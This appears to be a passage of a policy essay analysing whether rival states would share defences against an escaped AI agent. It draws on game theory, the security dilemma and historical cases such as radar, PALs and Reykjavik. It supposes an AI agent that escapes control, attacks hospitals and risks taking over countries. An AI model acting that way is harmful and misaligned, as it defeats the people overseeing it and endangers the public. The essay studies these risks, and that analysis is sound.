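| Refusing raises Norland's part to 65 | 58.5 or 50: refuses | 45.5 or 45: refuses | 45.5 or 40: refuses |
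| A takeover counts as −50 instead of 0 | 49 or 50: shares | 27 or 40: shares | 27 or 30: shares |

Relative power rarely determines everything a country has. If Estmark became somewhat stronger, Norlanders would still live in their houses and draw their salaries. In the second row, each country keeps 30 units whatever happens, and power settles only the other 40. Norland then shares in all three cases. As in Powell's model, the amount that power settles depends on the cost of force.

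The total may also grow. Estmark's companies could use the defensive model to write better software, and some of the benefit would reach Norland through trade. A 10% increase in the total is enough to reverse both refusals.

The fixed shift in power, from 60 to 50, is just as questionable, but correcting it can favour either sharing or refusing. Estmark may build a similar model on its own within a year or two, in which case Norland's 60 was temporary anyway and Norland gives up less by sharing. But the agent is damaging Estmark more than Norland, so every month of refusal weakens Estmark further. If that raises Norland's part from 60 to 65, Norland refuses to share even when sharing would cut the risk from 30 per cent to 10.

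The most doubtful assumption may be that an AI takeover is no worse for Norland than being left with nothing by Estmark. Subjection to a foreign power is terrible, but people have survived it and sometimes won their independence back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states competing to develop superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. It accounts for this difference by letting the cost of losing control exceed the entire benefit of winning safely. If Norland's government ranks a takeover more than 40 units below being left with nothing, it shares in all three cases. A government that considers defeat by Estmark as bad as extinction will not rank a takeover lower, and some governments do talk this way about their enemies.

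Norland will not know p0 precisely, but uncertainty alone does not favour refusal. Suppose half its advisers put the risk at 10 per cent and half at 50, and all agree that sharing would halve it. The first group recommends refusing and the second recommends sharing. If the government gives both views equal weight, it expects 42 from refusing and 42.5 from sharing, so it narrowly shares. The second group's view has more effect on the result because that group expects sharing to cut the risk by 25 percentage points, while the first expects a cut of only 5.

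In the example, the loss of power and the risk of takeover are also separate quantities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that they rise together. It argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, and that this is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. If that is right, Norland has most to lose by sharing in the same situations in which it has most to fear from the AI. The argument fits the race to build superintelligence better than it fits a defence, because a model that repairs software might shift power considerably without making a takeover more likely.

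*The Manhattan Trap* also predicts that states will see a rival's superintelligence project as an existential threat and a reason for military action. Norland's figure of 60 units holds only if Estmark accepts being left behind. If refusing to share also carried even a one-in-ten chance of a war that ruined both countries, Norland's 54 units at a 10 per cent risk would fall to 48.6, less than the 50 it would get by sharing.

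### The least careful country and the best defender

So far the reduction in risk has been an assumed figure. Its size depends largely on whose efforts keep everyone safe. Economists traditionally assumed that the total amount of a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone whoever provides it, is the sum of people's contributions. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides, while under the best-shot rule, everyone gets as much as the largest one provides.

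Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* recounts how Hirshleifer illustrated weakest-link goods with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest section, however high the others are. The search for a vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, because one success is enough.

Free riding should be least common under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who contributes too little reduces his own protection along with everyone else's. It should be most common under the best-shot rule, where each person hopes someone else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had players contribute one after another under each rule and found strong support for both predictions.

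Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing his duty. The finding cannot carry over unchanged to Norland, because Norland worries about what a rival will do with its strength once the threat has passed, and neighbours filling sandbags do not usually worry about that.

A simple game that Brooks reproduces from a textbook illustrates the difference. Two players can each pay 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 if both do. A player who contributes alone loses 1. It makes sense to contribute if you are more than 50 per cent sure that the other player will. Now suppose each player also counts half of any gap between them (a k of 0.5). Contributing alone becomes worse, because the other player has pulled ahead, and holding back while the other contributes becomes mildly attractive. Each player now has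 to be more than 75 per cent sure of the other. At a k of 1, each has to be certain. Under Grieco's formula, mutual contribution is still at least as good for each player as any other outcome, but it requires much more trust.

With AI, the weakest link would be the country most likely to let a dangerous system escape. Suppose a system capable of taking over has a 5 per cent chance of escaping in Norland, which has the defence, and a 26 per cent chance in Estmark, which does not. The chance of an escape in at least one country is then about 30 per cent. If Estmark gets the defence and its chance also falls to 5 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 10 per cent. In the original example, Norland shares the defence at these figures. Helping its rival is by far the best way for Norland to protect itself, because even if it cut its own 5 per cent to zero at enormous expense, it would still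 face a 26 per cent risk from Estmark.

Norland still does better by protecting Estmark when other countries are just as careless. If a third country also has a 26 per cent chance of an escape, the total risk is 48 per cent without sharing and 33 per cent if Estmark alone gets the defence. Norland's expected payoff is 31.2 if it refuses and 33.4 if it shares. Sharing raises Estmark's chance of avoiding an escape from 0.74 to 0.95, so the overall chance of keeping control rises by the same proportion with or without the third country, and Norland's decision depends only on that proportion.

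Brooks has a better objection to the weakest-link story. A nervous resident of Anarchia can build a dyke around his whole property, including the side that faces his neighbour. If two people share a square island, each has two lengths of coast to protect, counting the two half-sides as one. A resident who encloses his half has to build three lengths instead of two, but he no longer depends on his neighbour. The neighbour can then use the dyke down the middle and build only two lengths himself, so together they build five lengths when four would have been enough.

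Norland's equivalent would be to cut its networks off from Estmark's, or to inspect everything that comes across. Suppose this lowers the risk from an escape in Estmark from 26 per cent to 10. The total risk to Norland is then 14.5 per cent, and it can expect 51.3 units minus the cost of the barrier, compared with 45 from sharing. If the barrier costs less than about 6 units, Norland builds it and leaves Estmark to face the agent alone. Estmark's safety affects Norland's only if the danger can cross the border. A barrier could work against an agent that spreads through ordinary computer networks and is not especially clever. It is much less plausible against a system that could take over a country of Estmark's size, since that system could then use the country's factories, money and people to get through.

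Best-shot protection has the opposite result. If Norland's model could find the agent on any server in the world and shut it down, Norland would lose 10 units by giving Estmark a copy and would be no safer, so it would keep the model to itself. Estmark would still be safe from the agent, though weaker than Norland, so the refusal would not harm the common defence. Estmark's government might still worry, because a country that depends on its rival's goodwill for protection against a takeover can expect the rival to use that dependence as leverage in trade negotiations.

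Ordinary best-shot goods suffer because everybody waits for somebody else to provide them. Rivalry may help, because the country with the best defence against AI also gains power over the others. Norland would much rather have 60 units to Estmark's 40 than the reverse, so it has a reason to build the defence even if Estmark benefits without contributing. The same reason might also lead both countries to rush to build their own defences and keep quiet about what goes wrong.

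Many defences will fall somewhere between the two rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described a range of cases between weakest-link and simple addition. Contributions are ranked from smallest to largest, and each is given a weight. If only the smallest has weight, the rule is weakest-link, and if all have the same weight, they simply add up. One defence can also involve different rules at different stages. Finding a flaw in a widely used program and writing the repair is a best-shot task, because it only needs doing once. Installing the repair is close to weakest-link, because the agent can use any unrepaired server. Norland could keep the model that finds the flaws and send Estmark the repairs, which would protect both countries while Norland gave up less power.

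### Putting the danger into the sum

Some recent work on AI rivalry leaves the common danger out of the calculation. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the international competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's security is

U = m(own) − ψ × m(rival)

Here m is the capability of a country's AI, and ψ is a rivalry coefficient above zero that sets how much the rival's capability counts against that country. Aligning AI slows the growth of its capability, so each country does as little alignment as it can get away with, and both end up with less aligned systems than would be best for the world.

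Catalini and colleagues say that governments neglect the danger of misaligned AI because defeat by a rival is immediate and misalignment is a problem for later. But the formula has no term for a loss that both countries would suffer, so under it a country always does worse by sharing a defence that makes its rival more capable. If Norland's gift adds 10 to Estmark's capability and nothing to its own, Norland's security falls by 10ψ, even if the gift was the only thing preventing an AI takeover of both countries.

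The missing term also undermines the claim that rivalry causes the neglect. Even if ψ is zero, so that neither country cares about the other, alignment still slows a country down and brings it no benefit in the formula, so each country would neglect it anyway. If ψ is between zero and 1 and the two countries are equally capable, slowing down together makes both worse off. That is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from mutual restraint. The two countries can gain by cooperating only if ψ is above 1 or the formula includes some cost of misalignment.

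Multiplying the whole expression by the chance that humans keep control would account for that loss. Suppose Norland's capability is 60 and sharing raises Estmark's from 40 to 50, while the risk of takeover falls from 30 per cent to 10. With a ψ of 0.5, Norland's security is 0.7 × 40 = 28 if it refuses and 0.9 × 35 = 31.5 if it shares, so it shares. With a ψ of 1, the figures are 14 and 9, so it refuses. A state may therefore refuse to share despite a large common danger if the rivalry is bitter enough. Above a ψ of 1.2, Norland's score with a protected Estmark falls below zero, the score for a takeover, so Norland would prefer an AI takeover to living beside a strengthened Estmark. Few governments would admit to that preference, so a very high ψ is hard to believe when the threat is this serious.

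Catalini and colleagues propose that democracies form a coalition that lets AI services into its markets only if they meet safety standards the coalition can check. That might give a rival's companies a reason to be careful, but it would not by itself give a defence to a rival government that could not build one.

Roussel and colleagues include the shared loss, and their results are much less uniform. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers and concede that such estimates are very uncertain. If the states think losing control would be harmful enough, both pause even if they do not trust each other. If they think it would be less harmful, both race, especially if they are nearly level. In between, each would pause if it could be sure the other would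 too, which is also how *The Manhattan Trap* describes the situation. A smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing easier, much as a smaller shift in power makes it easier for Norland to share.

In a fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion, the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause, while the state that is behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. This complicates sharing a defence, because a protected Estmark might feel safe enough to build its own AI faster. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists a related risk, that work on safety may also advance dangerous capabilities. Suppose the defence would cut the risk of takeover from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, but Estmark's extra speed would add back 7 points. Norland can then expect 41.5 units from sharing and 42 from refusing, so it keeps the model to itself.

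## How does a defence against AI come to threaten a partner?

Norland can alarm Estmark even if it shares nothing and runs the defensive model only on its own networks, because Estmark will still notice that its rival has an excellent tool for finding flaws in software both countries use. Norland already worries about what Estmark might do with a defence it received. Under the security dilemma, Estmark worries too, and it may stop sending the attack records that a joint defence depends on.

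Jervis observed that people who fear crime can move to a safer district, bar their windows and avoid dark streets without alarming anyone but criminals. States seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

### Jervis's two variables

In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things, one of which is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. This balance affects arms races because it determines how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. It also affects crises, because a state that would do better by striking first has a reason not to wait.

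Suppose Norland buys 100 units of arms and Estmark needs only 60 to feel as safe as before. Norland then needs 36 to answer those 60, Estmark needs about 22, and so on. Each purchase is smaller than the last, and together they total 250 units. If Estmark needed 120 units to answer the first 100, Norland would need 144 in return, and the purchases would grow without limit.

The other variable is whether the arms that protect a state also let it attack. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought nobody could separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. He said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons clearly belong to one category or the other, even if the boundary is blurred. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon. He proposed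 that a purely defensive weapon can keep others out of a country but cannot enter theirs. Forts fit this definition, as does a railway gauge that foreign trains cannot use.

Together the two variables give four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can tell offensive arms from defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | A security dilemma remains, but peaceful states can probably all be safe at once |
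| **States can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently and get some warning | Doubly safe: an aggressor gives itself away by what it buys and has little chance of winning |

Jervis thought most of history resembled the top right of the table. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, because its leaders believed that attack was easy and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. He argued that they would have been at the bottom right if they had understood machine guns and trenches. Leaders' beliefs can therefore create the dilemma even when the technology does not. This is a problem for AI, because nobody knows yet whether the technology favours attack or defence.

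*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) disputes the usual assumption that states are worse off the more the advantage shifts to offence. In its model, states fare best under a strong defensive advantage and worst under a moderate offensive one, which requires them to pay for large forces to deter attack. When offence is very strong, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. However, even a short war between Norland and Estmark would give the escaped agent time to spread.

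### Where do defences against AI belong?

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether a single verdict on whether cyberspace favours attackers is very useful. People use "offence-defence balance" to refer to spending, damage, coercion and several other things. It makes more sense to assess each defence separately.

Hardened networks, which intruders cannot easily enter, are the closest equivalent to forts. They cannot break into anything, and Estmark can see roughly what they are for. But forts can still alarm a neighbour, because they leave their owner freer to attack. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that Central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once German fortifications kept the French out. Similarly, Norland would be freer to use its own hackers if it no longer feared Estmark's.

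Automated vulnerability finding is much harder to tell from a weapon, because searching for a flaw to repair is the same work as searching for one to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens as both sides search harder. Suppose a program has N unknown flaws, of which an attacker finds A and the defenders find and repair D, and neither search affects the other. The attacker can then expect to be left with

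A × (N − D) / N

flaws that still work. In a program with 100 flaws, equal effort on both sides gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 95 | about 5 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first and the defender later. When each side finds only a few flaws, they will rarely be the same ones, so the attacker can exploit flaws the defender has missed. Once the defender can find nearly all of them, few are left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in land war, where an attacker can concentrate on the gaps in a thin line until the defender has enough troops to fill them.

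The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add every day, and it assumes that users install the repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies invest in defence. At a hospital that has not updated its software for a year, attackers can still use every flaw they find. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the attacker's AI can weaken the defender's AI as well as strengthen the attack, and this weakening effect matters more as the defender comes to rely on AI.

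The formula also shows what Norland would give up by sharing. Suppose Norland's model finds 80 of the 100 flaws, while Estmark's engineers find 20. Norland then has 64 ways into Estmark's systems, and Estmark has 4 into Norland's. If Estmark gets a copy that searches independently, each has 16. But two copies of one model would probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favours the defender. If both copies found the same 80, Norland would have no ways into Estmark's systems, and Estmark would still have only the 4 its engineers found. Norland would be no easier to attack, provided it had installed its repairs, so the deal would harm its spying more than its defence.

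How threatening a large monitoring system looks depends on where its sensors are. Jervis counted warning systems as defensive, and sensors on Norland's own machines seem to qualify. But a system that can spot an escaped agent among billions of ordinary connections has to read a lot of traffic, and some of Estmark's traffic passes through Norland. Records of that traffic could show which Estmark officials talk to each other.

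Aligned agents that hunt hostile ones are the hardest defences to tell from weapons. They have to get onto a machine, find a hidden program, and disable it before it copies itself elsewhere. An agent that can do this to an escaped AI could probably disable the software that runs Estmark's power stations. The agent would also work best unannounced, and Jervis thought weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

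### When defence begins on the rival's computers

Some defences require an intrusion, as Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). In a passage quoted by Defense One (2017), he wrote that states that want to protect their own networks "will sometimes intrude into the strategically important networks of other states". A satellite can watch an army from outside its borders, but according to Lawfare's review of the book, learning how a foreign hacking unit works often means getting into its computers.

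Vice's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* describes a case. The National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, entered computers that Chinese hackers were using and obtained source code and new tools. American defenders could feed what it learned into automated systems to help block later attacks. On this account the purpose was defensive, but a Chinese official who discovered the intrusion would have had little reason to believe that.

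The official would have had a point. A contributor to ISSF's *Roundtable 10 6* noted that software that spies on a network can often attack it as well. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, governments judge an intrusion partly by how much they trust the intruder and how important the network is. They are therefore most likely to see a defensive intrusion as preparation for an attack when trust is lowest.

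*The cybersecurity dilemma in a nutshell* summarises several objections that Buchanan considered. One is that states need not panic about cyberattacks, because cyberattacks do not threaten their existence. Buchanan replied that a threat can provoke a response without being existential. The objection is even weaker in Norland's case, because the agent might threaten a state's existence, so each government has a stronger reason to search for it wherever it runs.

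### How a joint defence could unravel

Suppose Norland and Estmark have been exchanging records of the escaped agent's attacks for six months. After the agent shuts down a hospital in Norland, Norland releases hunting agents on its own networks. The escaped agent retreats to the network of an Estmark power company, and one of the hunters follows it there. To see where the agent will go next, the hunter copies passwords and maps the company's network.

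Estmark's engineers find the hunter a week later. They cannot tell whether it was following the agent or preparing to turn off the electricity. Norland's explanation is true, but it is also what Norland would say if it were planning an attack. Estmark's generals point out that the records Estmark has been sending show which of its networks are easiest to enter. The government stops sending the records and places its own hunters in Norland's telephone system for early warning of what Norland will do next.

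When Norland finds those hunters, it concludes that Estmark was hostile all along. It stops sending its records and moves engineers from chasing the agent to searching for Estmark's software. The agent can now attack in one country, retreat to the other and reuse the same methods there, because neither government tells the other what it has seen. This outcome, which neither government wanted, doesn't require either of them to be greedy or especially foolish.

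### Reagan's offer to share a shield

Sharing a defence might seem to remove the problem, since neither side would then be the only one protected. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American research programme for shooting down nuclear missiles, with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

Missile defence reverses the usual meaning of offence and defence, as Jervis had pointed out. When each side can destroy the other's cities in revenge, neither dares to attack first, so a state that could protect its own cities would be free to start a war. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a simple formula for missile defence in which the expected number of hits is

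Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors. P is the chance that an interceptor hits its target, and Q is the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits its target. Suppose P is 80 per cent and Q is 100 per cent. Against 1,000 missiles, 1,000 interceptors would let about 200 through, which would be a catastrophe. But if the side with the interceptors struck first and destroyed 900 of those missiles, it could aim ten interceptors at each of the remaining 100, and almost certainly none would get through. An imperfect defence that is nearly useless against a full attack may therefore work very well against retaliation weakened by a first strike.

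At Reykjavik on 11 October, Reagan raised this fear himself, according to the American minutes in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He said the United States had neither the ability nor the intention to strike first. He proposed a treaty under which both countries would eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles and the United States would share the benefits of the defence. He also appealed to a common danger, saying the defence would protect people if a madman got such missiles, and named the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, as someone who would have used them.

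Gorbachev replied that he could not take the promise seriously, because the United States would not give his country oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. He said that sharing its high technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that the president knew what the project contained.

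The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot* attributed the summit's breakdown to Gorbachev's demand that the Americans confine SDI to the laboratory, not to this exchange. But Gorbachev would have had less reason to demand this if he had believed the Soviet Union would get the shield too.

It is harder to say how much Gorbachev feared SDI. He told Reagan that it was not a military concern at the time and that the Soviet response would be different in kind. He said his difficulty was persuading his own people and allies to accept missile cuts while the treaty limiting missile defences was breaking down. But the Nuclear Museum describes a Soviet suspicion that SDI would give the Americans a first-strike advantage, and a leader in Gorbachev's position had good reason not to admit to such a suspicion.

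Gorbachev's argument about milk factories doesn't depend on his private fears. If a government won't share minor technology, its promise to share something major is hard to believe. Reagan may well have been sincere, but he had little more than two years left in office and could not bind his successors. Chinese officials could raise the same objection if Washington offered Beijing a powerful defensive model while still restricting sales of advanced chips.

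### The asteroid deflection dilemma

The shield Reagan offered was meant to stop other countries' missiles, so it was tied to rivalry from the start. Asteroids have no government behind them, but Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, still warned that a defence against asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids. They wrote shortly before a comet struck Jupiter, when others were calling for technology to deflect threatening objects.

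Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Far more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so a hostile government would have many to choose from. Thousands of years might go by before anyone needed the defence. Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance Over* recounts a story Carl Sagan told to illustrate this "deflection dilemma". The people of Camarina, an ancient Greek city in Sicily, drained a marsh to improve public health. The marsh had also been keeping out their enemies, who then crossed the dry ground and destroyed them.

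Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* rejects the fear that asteroid deflection could be used as a weapon, and for now that seems right. A diverted asteroid could take years to arrive while astronomers everywhere watched it, and a state that wants to destroy a city already has missiles.

Those reassurances don't carry over well to AI. A hunting agent could reach its target in seconds, and other countries might not see it coming. Finding an asteroid is also a separate task from moving it, so rivals can share telescope observations for decades before anyone builds something that can deflect one. But to watch the escaped agent closely, Norland may need to be on the same server, where Norland could also do damage.

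### Can restraint be made visible?

If Estmark cannot tell what Norland intends, Norland might try to show it. Charles Glaser returned to Jervis's two variables in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). He argued that states can sometimes make themselves safer by choosing restraint and defensive arms, and that a rival can also learn something about their aims from these choices.

Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), analysed which gestures a rival should believe. A gesture is convincing if an aggressive state would lose too much by making it but a peaceful state would not. Suppose Estmark's trust is worth 5 units to Norland. A peaceful Norland would lose 2 units by giving up its hacking tools and an aggressive one would lose 12, so only a peaceful Norland would give them up. If either would lose just 1 unit, both would make the gesture and Estmark would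 learn nothing about which kind of Norland it faced.

A separable design can serve the same purpose. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to put guns only at the back of merchant ships, so that they could defend themselves but not start a fight. Jervis suggested that a nuclear power could likewise give up research into hunting submarines, which would leave its rival's missile submarines safe.

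Offensive realists, who believe that anarchy pushes states to seek as much power as they can, consider such signals hopeless because aggressors have an incentive to conceal their aims, as Blagden (2021) explains in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*. Kydd replies that aggressors lose something by concealing their aims, and that some gestures would require them to give up too much to be worth faking.

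With software, a state can appear to give up the ability to attack while losing almost nothing. Norland could publicly delete the part of its model that writes attacks but secretly keep a copy. Even an aggressive Norland could do this, so Estmark should give the gesture little weight. If a company releases a version that refuses to write attacks but keeps the full model for approved users, rival governments will assume that somebody has access to the full model.

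Jervis expected peaceful states to get warning of an attack because offensive weapons almost always take time to build and are hard to hide. Estmark could watch Norland build a fleet, but it would probably not notice Norland spending a weekend retraining a repair model to attack or copying it onto 10,000 more machines. Inspections might restore some of that warning if the two governments could agree on what inspectors may see.

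Even sending Estmark the finished repairs carries some risk. An engineer can compare the old code with the new, work out the flaw, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the repair. Norland can limit that risk by updating its own machines first. Norland will find it harder to prove that it has no hidden copy of an attacking model than to keep its hunters off Estmark's servers, where Estmark's engineers have at least a chance of catching them.

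## What have rivals shared in the past when they faced the same danger?

Governments faced versions of Norland's choice long before AI. In 1940 Britain had to decide whether to give away its best radar, and during the Cold War the United States had to decide whether to help Soviet officers lock their nuclear weapons. The two superpowers worked together against smallpox. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending influenza viruses to foreign laboratories. Three things matter in each case: how large the common danger was, how useful the defence could be against whoever gave it away, and which side was ahead.

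### Radar and the atomic bomb, 1940–45

By the late summer of 1940, Germany had beaten France and was bombing Britain. Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who advised the British government, led a mission that took much of Britain's secret military research to the United States. In September his team showed the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device small enough to hold in one hand. It produced radio waves about 10 centimetres long, with roughly a thousand times the power of the best American device at that wavelength. With waves that short, engineers could build radar that fitted into an aircraft and could detect a surfaced submarine.

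Tizard asked for nothing specific in return, although Britain badly needed American factories and laboratories. The Americans set up a large radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology within weeks. They refused to share the Norden bombsight because they feared the Germans would capture one from a British aircraft.

Britain shared the magnetron with the United States, though it was at least as useful in war as anything else in these four cases, so usefulness in war does not by itself prevent sharing. Britain did not expect to fight the United States, faced invasion, and could not make enough radar sets alone.

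Atomic research was harder to share, even between the same two countries. Britain was ahead at first. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and in October Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even carry it out jointly. The British were unenthusiastic, partly because they doubted that the Americans could keep a secret. By July 1942 the American effort was overtaking theirs. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and urged a merger while Britain still had something to contribute.

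In January 1943 James Conant, one of the scientists running the American atomic programme, ruled that the United States would share atomic information only if the recipient could use it in the current war. Britain was not building full-size plants, so under this rule it would learn very little about making the explosive material or the bomb. American officials suspected that the British wanted the information for their industry after the war. In May Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, told them that the aim was military and that Britain wanted to be able to make its own bomb after the war. The two sides were arguing about what Britain could later do with knowledge it had obtained honestly, not about whether either had broken a promise.

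Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against others or tell others about it only if both agreed. Churchill also gave up any post-war commercial advantage beyond what the American president considered fair, which was part of the gain the Americans had objected to. British scientists went to work in the American programme. The arrangement did not last long without a common enemy. In 1946 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that cut off most of the exchange, and Britain built its bomb alone.

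The Soviet Union was a rival in a way that Britain was not, though it was doing most of the fighting on land against Germany. The United States sent it enormous quantities of trucks, aircraft and food, and Britain sent radar sets for aiming anti-aircraft guns, but neither told it about the atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin, because he expected secrecy to lead to an arms race. They rejected his advice and agreed that steps should be taken to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew much more, partly from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British group and was spying for Moscow.

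The exclusion of the Soviet Union from the Allied bomb project is weak evidence that relative gains prevent a common defence, because it barely weakened the alliance. The Allies needed only one bomb project to succeed, and a second one in Moscow, starting late in a half-ruined country, would not have beaten Germany any sooner. In Norland's calculation, sharing would have left the risk about where it was and shifted a great deal of power. Nearly any government would refuse on those terms, including one that cared only moderately about its position. A refusal is stronger evidence when it leaves the refusing state in greater danger.

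### Locks for other people's nuclear weapons

Permissive action links (PALs) are coded devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Americans developed them to guard against unauthorised use by their own soldiers and allies. Around 1960, Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, toured bases in Europe with an inspection team and found armed nuclear bombs on aircraft that were ready to take off with foreign pilots in the cockpits. At a German airfield, the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The sentry told Agnew he would shoot the pilot for leaving without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

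The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) sets out a crash programme, drawn up by Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, to fit locks to American weapons in Europe. The case for locks also applied to Soviet weapons, because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could kill millions of Americans. The United States might then retaliate against a government that had never meant to attack.

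Permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, could give a rival a military advantage even though they add nothing to the force of an explosion. American commanders resisted PALs at first because they feared a lock might fail in a crisis. They later accepted them partly because they could spread locked weapons over many more bases in a tense period without losing control of them, making it harder for an enemy to destroy them all. A rival that received the locks could do the same.

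Accounts differ on what the Soviet Union received. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* dates the sharing of basic PAL designs to the early 1960s and notes that early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about weapons. Other histories date the first approach to the Soviets to 1971. According to one, Soviet officials were not interested because they relied on people watching other people.

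Both dates may be right. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, publicly discussed the locks in December 1962, and a government can tell a rival that an idea works years before it shares any technical drawings. It is also unclear what the Soviets did with the idea. A former Soviet general implied that his country had technical controls of some kind, and when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, nuclear weapons in Ukraine depended on electronic locks that Moscow controlled. It is not known how much of this the Soviets owed to the Americans.

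The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) acknowledges that a malfunction, a misread incident or an unauthorised act could set off a nuclear war despite the most elaborate precautions. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain its own safeguards and to notify the other at once of an accident that might lead to war, but the agreement did not commit either side to handing over equipment.

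In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States shared permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union but later failed to share them with other rivals. He attributes much of the difference to how complex the technology had become. An early PAL was a coded switch that interrupted the weapon's arming circuits, and an American could describe it to a Soviet scientist in an afternoon. Later PALs accept codes of up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers buried them deep inside the weapon so that a thief could not wire around them, which means an engineer cannot explain how they work without discussing the parts around them. Some of the skill is also hard to write down, so the receiving engineers have to learn it from people who have done the job, which takes time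 and some trust.

In the early 1990s, China asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. The Clinton administration refused because it thought explaining them would reveal too much about American warheads and help Chinese engineers build better ones. It was less worried that the locks themselves would make China stronger. Reagan's offer at Reykjavik to share a missile shield raised the same problem on a much larger scale.

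RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives another reason for the failure. American specialists had dealt with their Soviet counterparts before, but the lack of such contact with China and Pakistan hindered sharing, even though circumstances otherwise favoured it. China and the United States did have some earlier contact, however. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the two countries were cooperating on nuclear science, power and civil safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s, with the United States leading in everything and China keen to learn. If missing contact was still the obstacle by the 1990s, it was presumably contact between weapons designers. Their laboratories did begin exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these ended amid American accusations of Chinese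 espionage.

Washington feared that terrorists or rogue officers might get hold of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, though Pakistan was not a rival of the United States in the way China was. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration debated sharing permissive action links (PALs) with Pakistan. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes a New York Times report that the administration decided it could not share them, despite earlier American help to France and Russia on nuclear security.

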